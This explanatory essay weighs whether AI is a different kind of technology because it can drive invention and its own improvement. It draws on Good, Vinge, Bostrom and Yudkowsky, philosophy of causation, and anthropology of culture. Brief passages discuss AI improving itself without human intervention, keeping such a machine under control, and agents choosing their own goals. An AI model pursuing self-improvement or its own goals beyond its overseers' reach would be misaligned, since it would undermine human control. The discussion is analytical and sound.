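# Is AI a different kind of technology because it acts on invention itself?

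## What is the argument that AI is unlike other technologies?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, writing software or planning an experiment. The term also refers to the resulting machines. Some writers argue that AI does not belong in the same series as steam power, electricity and the computer, where people commonly place it, because human intelligence produced those earlier technologies, whereas AI is a way of producing more intelligence. If they are right, the history of earlier technologies is a poor guide to how AI will develop and how it will affect other fields.

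Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a short version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. He wrote that AI "does not belong in the same graph" as progress in medicine, manufacturing and energy. His reason was that human thought drives progress in those fields, and AI might one day drive it instead. A graph of progress over time would not show this difference, because the line for AI would rise much like the others.

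In the chapter, Yudkowsky writes that "sufficiently tall skyscrapers don't potentially start doing their own engineering." Building a taller tower doesn't make its architects any smarter, but a capable enough AI might take over engineering work, including the design of AI. He makes much the same point about flying cars and about hypothetical artificial blood cells that would let a person hold their breath for eight hours. These inventions would be astonishing, he argues, but they would not add to the intelligence that let humans dominate the Earth.

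### What "intelligence" means here

Yudkowsky wrote in the same chapter that human beings thought up both guns and money, which mice don't have. He argued that people who hear "intelligence" think of Einstein, so it sounds sensible to them to reply that intelligence is no match for a gun or for money.

Psychologists compare people using *g*, a statistical factor that summarises how scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Yudkowsky's argument is instead about the ability that separates humans from chimpanzees and lizards, which includes persuasion and long-term strategy as well as calculus. On a scale of this ability that starts at the amoeba, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein falls within a very small range.

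General-purpose intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across most fields, including fields the system wasn't built for. A narrow tool, such as a telescope or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does one kind of task. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined superintelligence as an intellect far better than the ablest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill.

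Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, also gave examples of what the definition excludes. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, although it achieves things that no single scientist could. It is too loosely connected to count as one intellect, and it does worse than a single person at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation.

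### Where the argument came from

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machine thinking, once it had started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject). The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for this, first in 1959 and then in the paper that later writers quote.

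Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, which could then design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and did not try to describe those: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument concerns only machine design, where the machines people design could eventually do the designing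 themselves.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, extended the argument from machine design to progress in general. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that progress would be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and he supported this with a comparison to evolution. Animals can adapt to a problem, but often no faster than natural selection, which tries out changes in the real world. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals.

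Vinge called this event the singularity, the point at which existing models of the future stop being useful. He denied that such a machine would be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He listed computers that "wake up" as one possible route to the singularity, along with large networks, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. His claim was therefore about greater-than-human intelligence, whether or not it runs on a computer.

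Bostrom turned the forecast into a claim about the nature of superintelligence, writing that it is "not just another technology, another tool that will add incrementally to human capabilities". In a section titled "Superintelligence is different", he listed eight ways it differs from ordinary inventions, and on that basis cautioned against predicting its arrival by extrapolating from the history of other technological breakthroughs.

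In a five-minute talk from 2007, Yudkowsky said, "Intelligence is the source of technology." If technology can in turn improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. The talk's main example is a brain-computer interface, not AI. If an interface made its users substantially smarter, they would probably design the next one, and the users of that one would do a better job on the third. Yudkowsky compared this to a pen standing on its end, which falls the rest of the way once it tilts a little. In the 2008 chapter, he added the graph and argued that people who class AI with gadgets underestimate its possible effects, both good and bad.

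Leaders of AI companies now use the idea in public. In a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, Anthropic co-founder Clark quoted Vinge and announced that the singularity had begun (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn 2026) collects similar remarks from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

### The argument in numbered form

Each of these authors stressed a different part of the argument, and none wrote it out as a list. Their versions combine into an argument with four premises.

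1. Intelligence produces technologies.
2. AI can add to intelligence or improve it.
3. A change in the producer changes the pace of all its products.
4. AI is itself one of those products.

Two conclusions come out of them.

5. AI alters the course of other fields (from premises 1, 2 and 3).
6. Nobody can read AI's own course off the course of other fields (from all four premises).

Premise 1 is a claim about history. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI, puts it this way: "one trick cured smallpox and built airplanes and cultivated wheat and tamed fire". Humans started without claws, armour or steel. The essay argues that they did all these things with a single ability, intelligence, rather than a separate talent for each. Scientists have not yet agreed on how that ability works.

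Premise 2 is true if AI can either add to intelligence or improve it. Adding to intelligence means supplying more of what already exists, such as a million extra researchers of ordinary talent. Improving it means supplying minds that can do what no existing mind can. Vinge drew a related distinction between "weak" superhumanity, which is a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong" superhumanity, which is a better mind. Speed alone would help a good deal. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would surely, over years of subjective time, come up with "helpful advice" that led to release. But Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would arrive at any human insight.

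Premise 3 extends the argument from one field to all fields. A better furnace improves steel and the things made from it, whereas better research ability improves work on furnaces, vaccines and batteries at once, since the same kind of thinking goes into each. The premise does not require every field to speed up by the same amount. In Bostrom's version, advanced AI will accelerate technological progress in all other fields. He expected a superintelligence to quickly develop almost any technology that people can now foresee, from very powerful computers to ways of eliminating ageing and disease.

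Premise 4 adds the possibility of feedback. People build AI through research, and AI can do research, so one gain in AI can help cause the next. Whether these gains accelerate or fade depends on how large each one is relative to the one before. Conclusion 5 would hold even without premise 4. If we had brilliant thinking machines that neither people nor the machines could work out how to build or improve, they would still speed up medicine and energy research, but they would not get better themselves. Because AI can contribute to its own improvement, its progress should not be forecast from the trends of other technologies.

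Conclusion 6 has a second source, which is easily confused with the first. Yudkowsky (2007) separated the two in a short essay on what he called the three major schools of thought about the singularity. In Good's view, the future of AI departs from the usual curve because of feedback. In Vinge's view, it is hard to foresee because it depends on minds smarter than the forecaster's, just as predicting Deep Blue's moves requires playing chess at Deep Blue's level. The third school, whose best-known member is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change drives further change and so accelerates.

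The three views support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. The strong form of Kurzweil's view is that technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can date the arrival of AI with fair precision. On this view, AI follows the same kind of trend as other technologies. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who holds that nobody can outguess such minds. The forecast also contradicts Good's school, which expects progress by then to run at the speed of transistors and outpace the old trend.

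### Claims that can hold separately

Four claims in Bostrom's list matter most here. He argues that a superintelligence would do better research than people, that artificial minds are cheap to copy, that superintelligence leads to more advanced superintelligence, and that artificial intellects may act on their own initiative. These claims seem to belong together because one imagined machine has all four properties, but each could be true while the others were false.

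AI could add to intelligence through copying alone, without superhuman talent. Bostrom observed that because an AI system is software, once the first one exists, another copy costs almost nothing apart from the hardware to run it. A hundred thousand copies of a program exactly as good as an average chemist would add to intelligence, and so satisfy premise 2, even if the program never had an idea beyond an average chemist's reach. A single system might instead do better science than anyone alive but need so much hardware that nobody could afford to run a second. Bostrom thought that efficiency might favour putting all the computing power into one great intellect.

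An AI could also be good at research without being able to improve itself. It might transform medicine but fail to improve its own design, either because AI research is harder than medicine or because the easy gains have run out. Other fields would then change course, as described in conclusion 5, while AI would level off like many earlier technologies. Bostrom expected self-improvement because a superintelligence could build better hardware and rewrite its own source code. Either could succeed without the other. He also thought the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. This is a separate claim, since AI could also improve itself slowly.

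Independent action is the feature least connected to the rest of the argument, because none of the numbered premises mentions it. A system could speed up every science while doing only what its operators asked. Hassabis seems to mean something like this when he calls AI "potentially the ultimate tool" for advancing knowledge, in an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Vinge, by contrast, would not call any machine of the kind Good described a "tool". Bostrom's position is in between. He thinks specialised superintelligences, which can think only about a restricted set of problems, may be feasible, but that a general one could make its own plans and is better thought of as an agent. Its motives need not be humanlike, and its only goal might be to serve people or to make paperclips. Whether AI acts independently matters mainly for how dangerous it is, and much less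 for whether it belongs on the graph.

### Today's systems and future ones

Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were all writing about machines that did not exist, so they made conditional claims about what would follow if people built a certain kind of machine. This is why Yudkowsky's sentence about skyscrapers includes the word "potentially". By 2026, some people were using the same vocabulary to make a different claim, about the present.

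Clark told the IMF that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity was under way, by which he meant AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep pace. His evidence came from existing systems. Researchers at Anthropic were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. AI systems had supplied core insights that helped solve old mathematical problems, biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI was increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely. Clark gave most weight to the fact that the same underlying technology was at work in each case, which makes it a machine version of the "one trick" in premise 1.

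Other reports from the same autumn describe similar results. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that one AI model had produced on more than 370 outstanding problems. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Such results bear on premise 2 as it applies now and do not depend on anyone having built a superintelligence.

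Claims about the next stage are forecasts or conditional arguments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that AI systems would before long be able to improve themselves without human intervention, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026). That would be Good's loop without people. Altman's forecast is about other fields, where he says one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. According to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026), he offered this as a possible result, not one already achieved, with computing power and slow institutions as the limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, makes a conditional claim, as earlier arguments did. It argues that AI that can meaningfully substitute for human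 research labour would probably compress decades of progress into years or months.

A person can accept either sort of claim and reject the other. Someone might agree that current systems have permanently changed mathematics but doubt that AI will ever improve itself without help. Someone else might see those systems as very good software, an ordinary kind of invention, and still expect the machine Bostrom describes.

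## What would make intelligence a different kind of cause?

Yudkowsky's point about skyscrapers and flying cars is that they are products, while intelligence makes products. But some of what people mean by calling intelligence "a different kind of cause" is also true of electricity, or even of a good hammer. The phrase can carry at least five claims:

1. Intelligence changes a rate of progress, not just a single product.
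2. It affects many fields.
3. It affects itself.
4. It starts and directs action, whereas a tool waits for someone to use it.
5. It can replace the inventor, whereas a tool only helps one.

The list and its tests are an interpretation of Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who did not sort their claims this way.

It also matters whether each claim describes a difference in kind or only in degree. A short ladder differs from a long one in degree, because adding rungs closes the gap, but it differs from an aeroplane in kind, because no number of rungs will make it fly.

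### One-off gains and lasting growth

Suppose a country spends 10% of its money on transport, and an invention halves the cost of transport. The country saves 5% of its spending. That is a big gain for one invention, but it happens once. Transport doesn't get cheaper again the next year, and the economy goes back to growing at its old rate. Economists call this a level effect.

Now suppose an invention raises productivity growth, the yearly rise in what people produce from the same amount of work, from 1% to 2%. Hardly anyone would notice in the first year. After five years, the economy is about 5% richer than it would have been, which roughly matches the transport saving. After 50 years, output per worker has grown by a factor of about 2.69 (1.02⁵⁰) instead of about 1.64 (1.01⁵⁰), which makes the economy about 64% richer. After a century, it is about 2.7 times as rich as it would have been.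 No improvement in transport could match this growth effect, since even free transport would save only 10%.

The test is whether yearly growth stays higher after everyone who is going to use the new technology has adopted it. If growth rises from 1% to 2% for ten years and then falls back to 1%, the economy ends up about 10% richer than it would have been, which is a level effect spread over a decade. In year six, this looks the same as a permanent rise in growth. AI could therefore raise growth for years while firms adopt it and still fail the test.

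A new 1% saving every year is an extra 1% of growth, so a lasting change in the growth rate differs in kind from any single saving but not from an endless series of them. Ordinary technological progress is plausibly such a series, produced by many inventions. The argument that AI is different in kind therefore depends on AI being a single cause that keeps producing savings.

By making research cheaper, AI could have either a level effect or a growth effect, depending on how a country uses the savings. Suppose research takes 2% of a country's spending and AI halves its cost. If the country does the same amount of research as before, it frees 1% of its spending for other uses, which is a one-time gain. If it spends the same money on twice as much research, it may get more inventions every year, for as long as there are good ideas left to find.

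### Many fields, and its own field

A cause's breadth is the number of fields in which it changes what people can do. Electricity affects many fields, and economists call inventions like it general-purpose technologies. Intelligence would presumably affect more, but that is only a difference of degree.

Breadth may even be a drawback. In *Politics*, Aristotle praised nature for not working like the smith who makes a Delphian knife for many uses. He thought an instrument is best when it has a single purpose.

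Causes also differ in how they contribute to other fields, which counting the fields doesn't show. Aristotle observed in the same book that shuttle-making supplies weaving with tools, while bronze-casting supplies sculpture with material. Electricity mostly supplies other fields with power. Intelligence would work out for them what to build, which is a different contribution even if both affected the same number of fields.

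The test for self-effect is whether an improvement makes the next improvement of the same thing quicker or cheaper. Many ordinary things pass this test. Smiths use hammers to make better hammers, and engineers use computers to design computer chips. The idea that two things can cause each other is also old. In *Physics*, Aristotle gave the example of hard work and fitness, which cause each other in different ways. Work produces fitness, which is the purpose of the work.

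Whether intelligence is a different kind of cause depends on how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Suppose a 10% improvement in an AI system helps its makers improve it by a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. The system levels off at about 21% better than it started. If each 10% gain leads to another 10%, the system keeps improving without limit. If each gain is larger than the one before and takes no longer to arrive, progress accelerates, which is what Good had in mind. The difference in the loop's strength is one of degree, but it becomes a difference of kind at a threshold. Showing that AI contributes to AI research therefore does not settle much, because AI also contributes when the loop is well below that threshold.

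### Tools, servants and craftsmen

Long before AI, philosophers distinguished causes that act from causes that someone uses. Aristotle held that we should look for the most precise cause. A man builds because he is a builder, and a builder builds because he has the art of building, so the art is the prior cause of the house. The bricks are also causes, but in a different sense, as what the house is made of.

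Yudkowsky's claim is similar, with intelligence in place of the builder's art. But Aristotle also wanted general effects matched with general causes and particular effects with particular causes. A sculptor is the cause of a statue, and *this* sculptor is the cause of *this* statue. By that rule, intelligence in general can explain why people have technology, but not why a particular engine appeared in a particular town and decade.

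A passage in Aristotle's *Politics* seems closer to AI. It comes from a chapter on slavery, which Aristotle defended. He wrote that some instruments are lifeless and others living, as a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the look-out. He counted the servant as an instrument too, one that "takes precedence of all other instruments". He added that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would have no need of servants, nor masters of slaves.

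Aristotle's imaginary tools do their work by "obeying or anticipating the will of others". A tool that anticipates what its owner wants shows some initiative, but Aristotle still counted it as a tool, presumably because it serves someone else's purpose. So a machine could act without waiting for each instruction and still be a tool in his terms.

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas drew the line more sharply in the *Summa Theologiae*, where he distinguished principal from instrumental causes while asking whether sacraments such as baptism cause grace. A principal cause works through its own form, and its effect resembles that form, as when fire makes something else hot. An instrumental cause works only because a principal agent moves it, and its effect resembles the agent's plan. A couch resembles "the art which is in the craftsman's mind", not the axe that shaped it. The axe does contribute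 something of its own, since it cuts because it is sharp, and it helps to make the couch only by cutting.

This gives two questions to ask about any supposed tool. Who set it in motion, and whose plan does the result resemble? For an axe, both answers are the craftsman. Aquinas was writing about God and priests, and applying his questions to AI goes well beyond anything he said. But suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to settle a conjecture, and it returns a proof that nobody had thought of. The mathematician set the system in motion and chose the goal, but the proof doesn't resemble any plan in the minds of the mathematician or the engineers who trained the system. So the system is an instrument with respect to the goal, but looks more like a principal cause with respect to the content of the proof.

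Aquinas held that a thinking being can be an instrument, as a priest is when he confers a sacrament. He called good priests living instruments and wicked ones lifeless instruments, but thought both could validly confer a sacrament, because an instrument's other qualities don't affect what it does as an instrument. A pipe, for example, carries water whether it is silver or lead. AI differs from the pipe because a better system finds better proofs, but intelligence alone doesn't make it something other than an instrument.

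A fair test of the fourth claim is who chooses the next goal when the current one is finished. Choosing goals is a difference in kind, because sharpening an axe never makes it able to decide what to build. The change could still come gradually. A manager might ask a system for one line of code, later for a whole program, and eventually for "something customers would pay for", which leaves the system to choose most of the smaller goals. How far AI systems will be agents rather than tools is a separate debate.

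### Helping an inventor or replacing one

A technology replaces human inventors if invention continues without them. A microscope fails this test because it can't discover anything without a biologist.

Suppose a research project consists of ten tasks that each take a scientist a week, and a machine learns to do nine of them almost instantly. The scientist now finishes a project every week instead of every ten weeks. If the machine does 99% of the work, the scientist becomes 100 times as productive, but the scientist's time still limits how many projects get done. When the machine does the last 1% as well, that limit disappears, and output depends on how many machines people can run and on whatever else the projects require.

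Fully replacing human researchers is a difference in kind, even though each step towards it is a difference of degree. An AI's good record as an assistant is therefore weak evidence that it could replace them, since the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. A machine would pass the test if it could do everything an ordinary researcher does, but not if it always needed a person to check its ideas, however good they were.

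Replacing the inventor is also different from choosing goals. Aristotle's self-moving shuttle replaces the weaver but still makes the cloth its owner wanted. An AI system could likewise do all the work of inventing a battery that a company had ordered. Conversely, a system might choose its own goals but be a poor inventor.

The scientist's time may not be the only limit on invention. If each project also needs a six-month trial, a machine that takes over all the thinking does not shorten the trial. Replacing the inventor removes one constraint, and how much that speeds up invention depends on the others.

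### Why call intelligence "the" cause?

Making a new battery takes intelligence, but it also takes lithium, investors, a factory and a legal system that lets its makers profit from it. If the battery couldn't exist without every one of these, why should we treat intelligence as a different kind of cause?

Philosophers call this the problem of causal selection. *Causal selection in context* (Farrell, 2025) illustrates it with a forest fire started by a dropped cigarette. The oxygen in the air was just as necessary as the cigarette, but everyone blames the cigarette. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that science gives no basis for singling out the cigarette, and that what people call "the cause" rather than a "condition" reflects what they happen to care about. If he was right, "intelligence produces technology" is no better supported than "metal produces technology".

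The most common modern idea of a cause doesn't make intelligence a different kind of cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the idea is roughly that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way is a means of changing the second. James Woodward, an American philosopher of science, developed an influential version that calls such changes interventions. Intelligence counts as a cause of batteries under this idea, but so do money and lithium.

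A more promising reply is that people call a factor "the" cause when it is the one that varies. Oxygen is nearly always present, so people usually explain a fire by citing the spark. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, considers a fire in a manufacturing plant that normally keeps oxygen out. There, people would cite the oxygen. The chemistry of burning is the same in both cases, but a different factor has departed from its usual state.

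Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, tried to turn this into an answer to Mill. His subject was genetics, where biologists routinely give genes the credit for traits that also depend on the rest of the cell. His answer rests on what he called actual difference-makers. In the simplest case, as Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, sets it out, something is the actual difference-maker for a trait in a given population if it meets these conditions:

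- It is a cause of the trait.
- The trait really does vary within the population.
- The causal link holds across the other conditions that vary there.
- Variation in the cause fully accounts for the variation in the trait.

When several factors each account for part of the variation in an effect within a population, each is *an* actual difference-maker. A cause that doesn't vary in that population is only a potential difference-maker.

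Waters's example was a classic experiment on eye colour in fruit flies. An eye needs many molecules to have any colour, but these didn't vary among the experimental flies. One gene did vary, and its variation accounted for all the difference in eye colour. That makes the gene the actual difference-maker, and once the population is specified, this is a fact about the flies that doesn't depend on the biologists' preferences.

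Waters did not discuss AI, but his test applies to it. Societies have never been able to increase their supply of intelligence quickly, since schools and population growth help but take decades. For most practical purposes, intelligence was like the oxygen in the forest, necessary but hard to vary. If AI lets people add large amounts of it in a few years, intelligence becomes variable, like the oxygen in the plant. This seems the best reason to single out intelligence today, and it holds even if intelligence is no more fundamental than money or metal.

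The same test shows how easily the claim could fail. If two laboratories have identical budgets, equipment and rules, but only one has a powerful AI system and that one makes more discoveries, AI is the actual difference-maker. If both have the AI system but only one has the money for experiments, money is the actual difference-maker.

In history, too, whether intelligence is the cause of technology depends on what is being compared. People and mice differ enormously in intelligence, so someone comparing them could truthfully call it the cause. The same claim would be badly wrong in a comparison of Europe in 1700 with Europe in 2000, because inborn mental ability probably differs far less between them than knowledge, wealth and institutions do.

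### Who chooses the comparison?

The main objection to Waters also concerns this dependence on the comparison. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that once someone has chosen a population, the facts settle which factor is the actual difference-maker. Waters treated that choice as only specifying which effect needs explaining, which everyone agrees interests can guide. Northcott replies that the choice also excludes some of the causes. A fly without a certain protein might also have a different eye colour, but the explanation omits the protein only because every fly in the experiment had it. Interests therefore still affect which causes are selected, through the choice of population, so Mill's problem remains.

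Another complaint is that biologists give genes a special role even where nothing varies. Weber cites the experiment in which Heinrich Matthaei and Marshall Nirenberg began to crack the genetic code, using an artificial RNA that repeated a single chemical letter. The sequence did not vary, but it seems natural to give the RNA the same role there as in ordinary cells. *How Biological Technology Should Inform the Causal Selection Debate* defends Waters on this point, arguing that he allowed several ways of choosing an actual population, and that choosing the flies in a laboratory is only one of them.

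Farrell's own objection is that what scientists aim to explain depends partly on which causes their existing methods can handle. This challenges a suggestion by other philosophers, notably Lauren Ross, that scientists' interests set the aim of an explanation and the facts then determine which cause best serves it. Methods could easily shape explanations in a similar way with AI. A company that builds AI models can vary the models and the computing power behind them, but not patent law or the number of hospitals willing to run a trial, so it may end up explaining progress by the things it knows how to change.

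Northcott's objection seems right, but it weakens the argument about AI less than it weakens Waters's claim about genes. Waters wanted to show that genes are special regardless of anyone's interests. People who ask about AI usually have a comparison in mind already. They want to know what would happen if the supply of machine intelligence grew a great deal while the rest of the world started out as it is now. That question is reasonable, and its answer doesn't depend on the interests of whoever asks it. The objection does rule out moving from "intelligence makes the difference here" to "intelligence is the real cause of progress" without stating a comparison.

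Weber borrows a way to tell sensible comparisons from silly ones from the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe. A student who fails a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, or if she had stayed sober the night before, but only the second possibility is worth her attention. In biology, Weber limits the relevant changes to those that natural processes could also produce and that the organism could survive. A similar limit for AI would include only changes that people could plausibly make over the period in question. Adding a million artificial researchers might qualify, but adding them to a world with unlimited laboratories would not.

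### How finely intelligence controls its effects

Even among factors that vary, some give much finer control than others. Woodward calls this specificity and illustrates it with a radio. The on-off switch determines whether there is any sound, while the tuning dial determines which station plays. In the definition Weber quotes from Woodward's 2010 paper, a cause is specific when it has many possible states and different states mostly lead to different effects.

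Changing a DNA sequence, for example, can produce a vast number of different proteins. Some other parts of the cell also influence which protein results, by cutting and rejoining the RNA copied from a gene. Some genes yield several hundred different proteins this way, but still far fewer than changes to the sequence could produce. Weber concludes that a sliding scale of specificity could replace the sharp division between parts of the cell that carry information and parts that don't.

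Intelligence plausibly ranks high on this scale as a cause of technology, though none of these philosophers applies the scale this way. Giving an engineering team more money is rather like flipping a switch, because it makes some result more likely but does little to determine which one. Thought works more like a dial, because different ideas lead to different machines. This fits the intuition that a bridge's design comes from its engineers and not from the bank that financed it.

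Specificity ranks intelligence high among causes, but it doesn't make intelligence a different kind of cause, because other causes are specific too. A funder who picks one project out of a thousand also has fine control over the outcome. Weber finds the same problem in the cell, where molecules called transfer RNAs could in principle control protein sequences as finely as DNA does. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues show in *Measuring causal specificity* that a cause's specificity is not well defined until someone specifies how probable each of its states is. A million copies of one AI model that all tend to have the same idea would therefore offer less variety, and so less specific control, than a million people who think differently.

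Woodward also ranks causes by stability, meaning how well a causal link holds when the surroundings change. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin and so leaves them illiterate. Skin colour causes illiteracy there, but wouldn't in a fairer society. The link between intelligence and technology is surely more stable, since clever people have invented things under all sorts of governments. But it also depends on the surroundings, since even a very talented person couldn't build a particle accelerator on a desert island.

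In *Interactive causes and causal selection*, Frühstückl (2025) distinguishes two kinds of background condition that philosophers usually group together. An enabling condition lets a cause have any effect at all, as oxygen lets a spark start a fire. A modifying condition changes the size or direction of the effect. His example is a fertiliser that helps plants in slightly acidic soil but harms them when the soil is strongly acidic or alkaline.

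Much invention seems to require laboratories and raw materials, and extra intelligence achieves little without them. Institutions seem to matter more for what people invent than for whether they can invent at all. The same increase in research ability might give one country cheaper medicines and another, where the army directs most research, better weapons.

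## Is intelligence what produced human technology?

The argument's first premise is that intelligence produces technologies. This fits the difference between people and other animals much better than the difference between people today and people 10,000 years ago, who had much the same brains but almost none of the technology. Some anthropologists and AI researchers therefore attribute technology mostly to culture, meaning what people learn from one another, rather than to the power of individual brains.

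### The case from chimpanzees

In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky wrote that people who say intelligence is no match for a gun talk "as if guns had grown on trees". The essay describes the world of five million years ago, when predators had teeth and claws and their prey had shells and venom. Our ancestors had soft fingers that couldn't break a tree or melt metal. Anyone watching would have found it absurd that their descendants might set off nuclear explosions or edit DNA.

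In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky also observes that someone in 1517 who saw an air conditioner's design couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature. He thinks a similar but much larger gap separates people from chimpanzees. But the air conditioner is an awkward example for him, because people in 1517 were presumably about as intelligent as people in 2017, though they lacked five centuries of physics.

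The chimpanzee comparison is also a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online forum post, considers other pairs of species. Chimpanzees seem cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards' lives, and leopards fairly often kill them. If power over the world rose steadily with intelligence, we would expect chimpanzees to have at least a little of the power that people have. The post suggests that people crossed some threshold that no other animal has.

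A big brain doesn't seem to have been enough to produce human technology. A commenter on the post quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Another commenter dates the first *Homo sapiens* to roughly 200,000 years ago, farming to 12,000 and writing to 5,000. By those dates, our species went without farming for 94% of its history. Chapman adds that the growth in human power since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't come from a rise in innate intelligence. He may underrate early humans. Another commenter replies that they already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from each other.

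### What culture adds

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people dominate other animals because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that build up over generations as people learn from others. Clarke and Heyes (2016) are sympathetic to this general view in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, their review of his book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich credits inherited tools and social arrangements, rather than the "smartness" of individuals, for people's ability to live almost anywhere.

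One example from the discussion under the forum post is that most people can learn arithmetic, but few could have invented Arabic numerals. A commenter with a physics degree says they have no idea how to make bronze. The same commenter says Henrich's book has many examples of European explorers who died because they lacked the knowledge that local hunter-gatherers had.

Henrich also gives brains a role. In his account, cooking and other food processing allowed smaller stomachs and bigger brains to evolve, and bigger brains could then absorb more culture. Brains and culture each helped cause the other over that long period, so it makes little sense to ask which was responsible. The question makes more sense for the last 10,000 years, because culture changed enormously in that time while brains hardly changed.

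It's also hard to match changes in the brain to the archaeological dates. Technology changed much faster after the old style of stone handaxe disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago, and some researchers think a change in the brain, such as better working memory, was the cause. *The acheulean handaxe* (2016) argues that such a change around 100,000 years ago could explain why signs of modern behaviour appear at African sites from 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, but not why they vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later return. The paper is at least as critical of the main rival hypothesis.

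### A test with toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, looked for the abilities that set people apart from other apes before they go to school. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the tests over several days. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as learning from a demonstration or working out what someone was trying to do.

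If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outscored the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task. If people have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, the children should have been ahead mainly on the social tasks. The table gives the share of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
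| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Judging which tools will work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at physical tasks overall, and much worse at using the stick. They were about twice as good at social tasks, and the gap was by far the biggest in learning from a demonstration. This is strong evidence that people start life with an unusual talent for learning from others.

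The study is weaker evidence that people lack an advantage in raw intelligence. The children beat both species of ape on three of the four causality tasks, the ones that required a judgement before acting. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. That ability would be useful even to an inventor with nobody to learn from. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with much more developed apes. The researchers chose children that young to exclude the effects of schooling, but a toddler's brain still has years of growth ahead, and the study can't show how much of an adult's ability comes from that growth and how much from teaching.

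Social skill can't fully explain human technology either. Herrmann and colleagues mention that domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, and dogs haven't invented anything. Learning from others is also something brains do, and people seem to have cumulative culture partly because their brains are exceptionally good at it.

### Do bigger groups have better tools?

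If culture produces technology, groups of equally intelligent people should differ in their tools for cultural reasons. Henrich proposed in 2004 that population size is one such reason. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) describes his model, in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is imperfect, so most learners end up less skilled than their teacher, but a few do as well or better. A large population is likely to include such a learner, but a small one may not. When it doesn't, the next generation learns from a less skilled teacher, and over many generations the skill declines.

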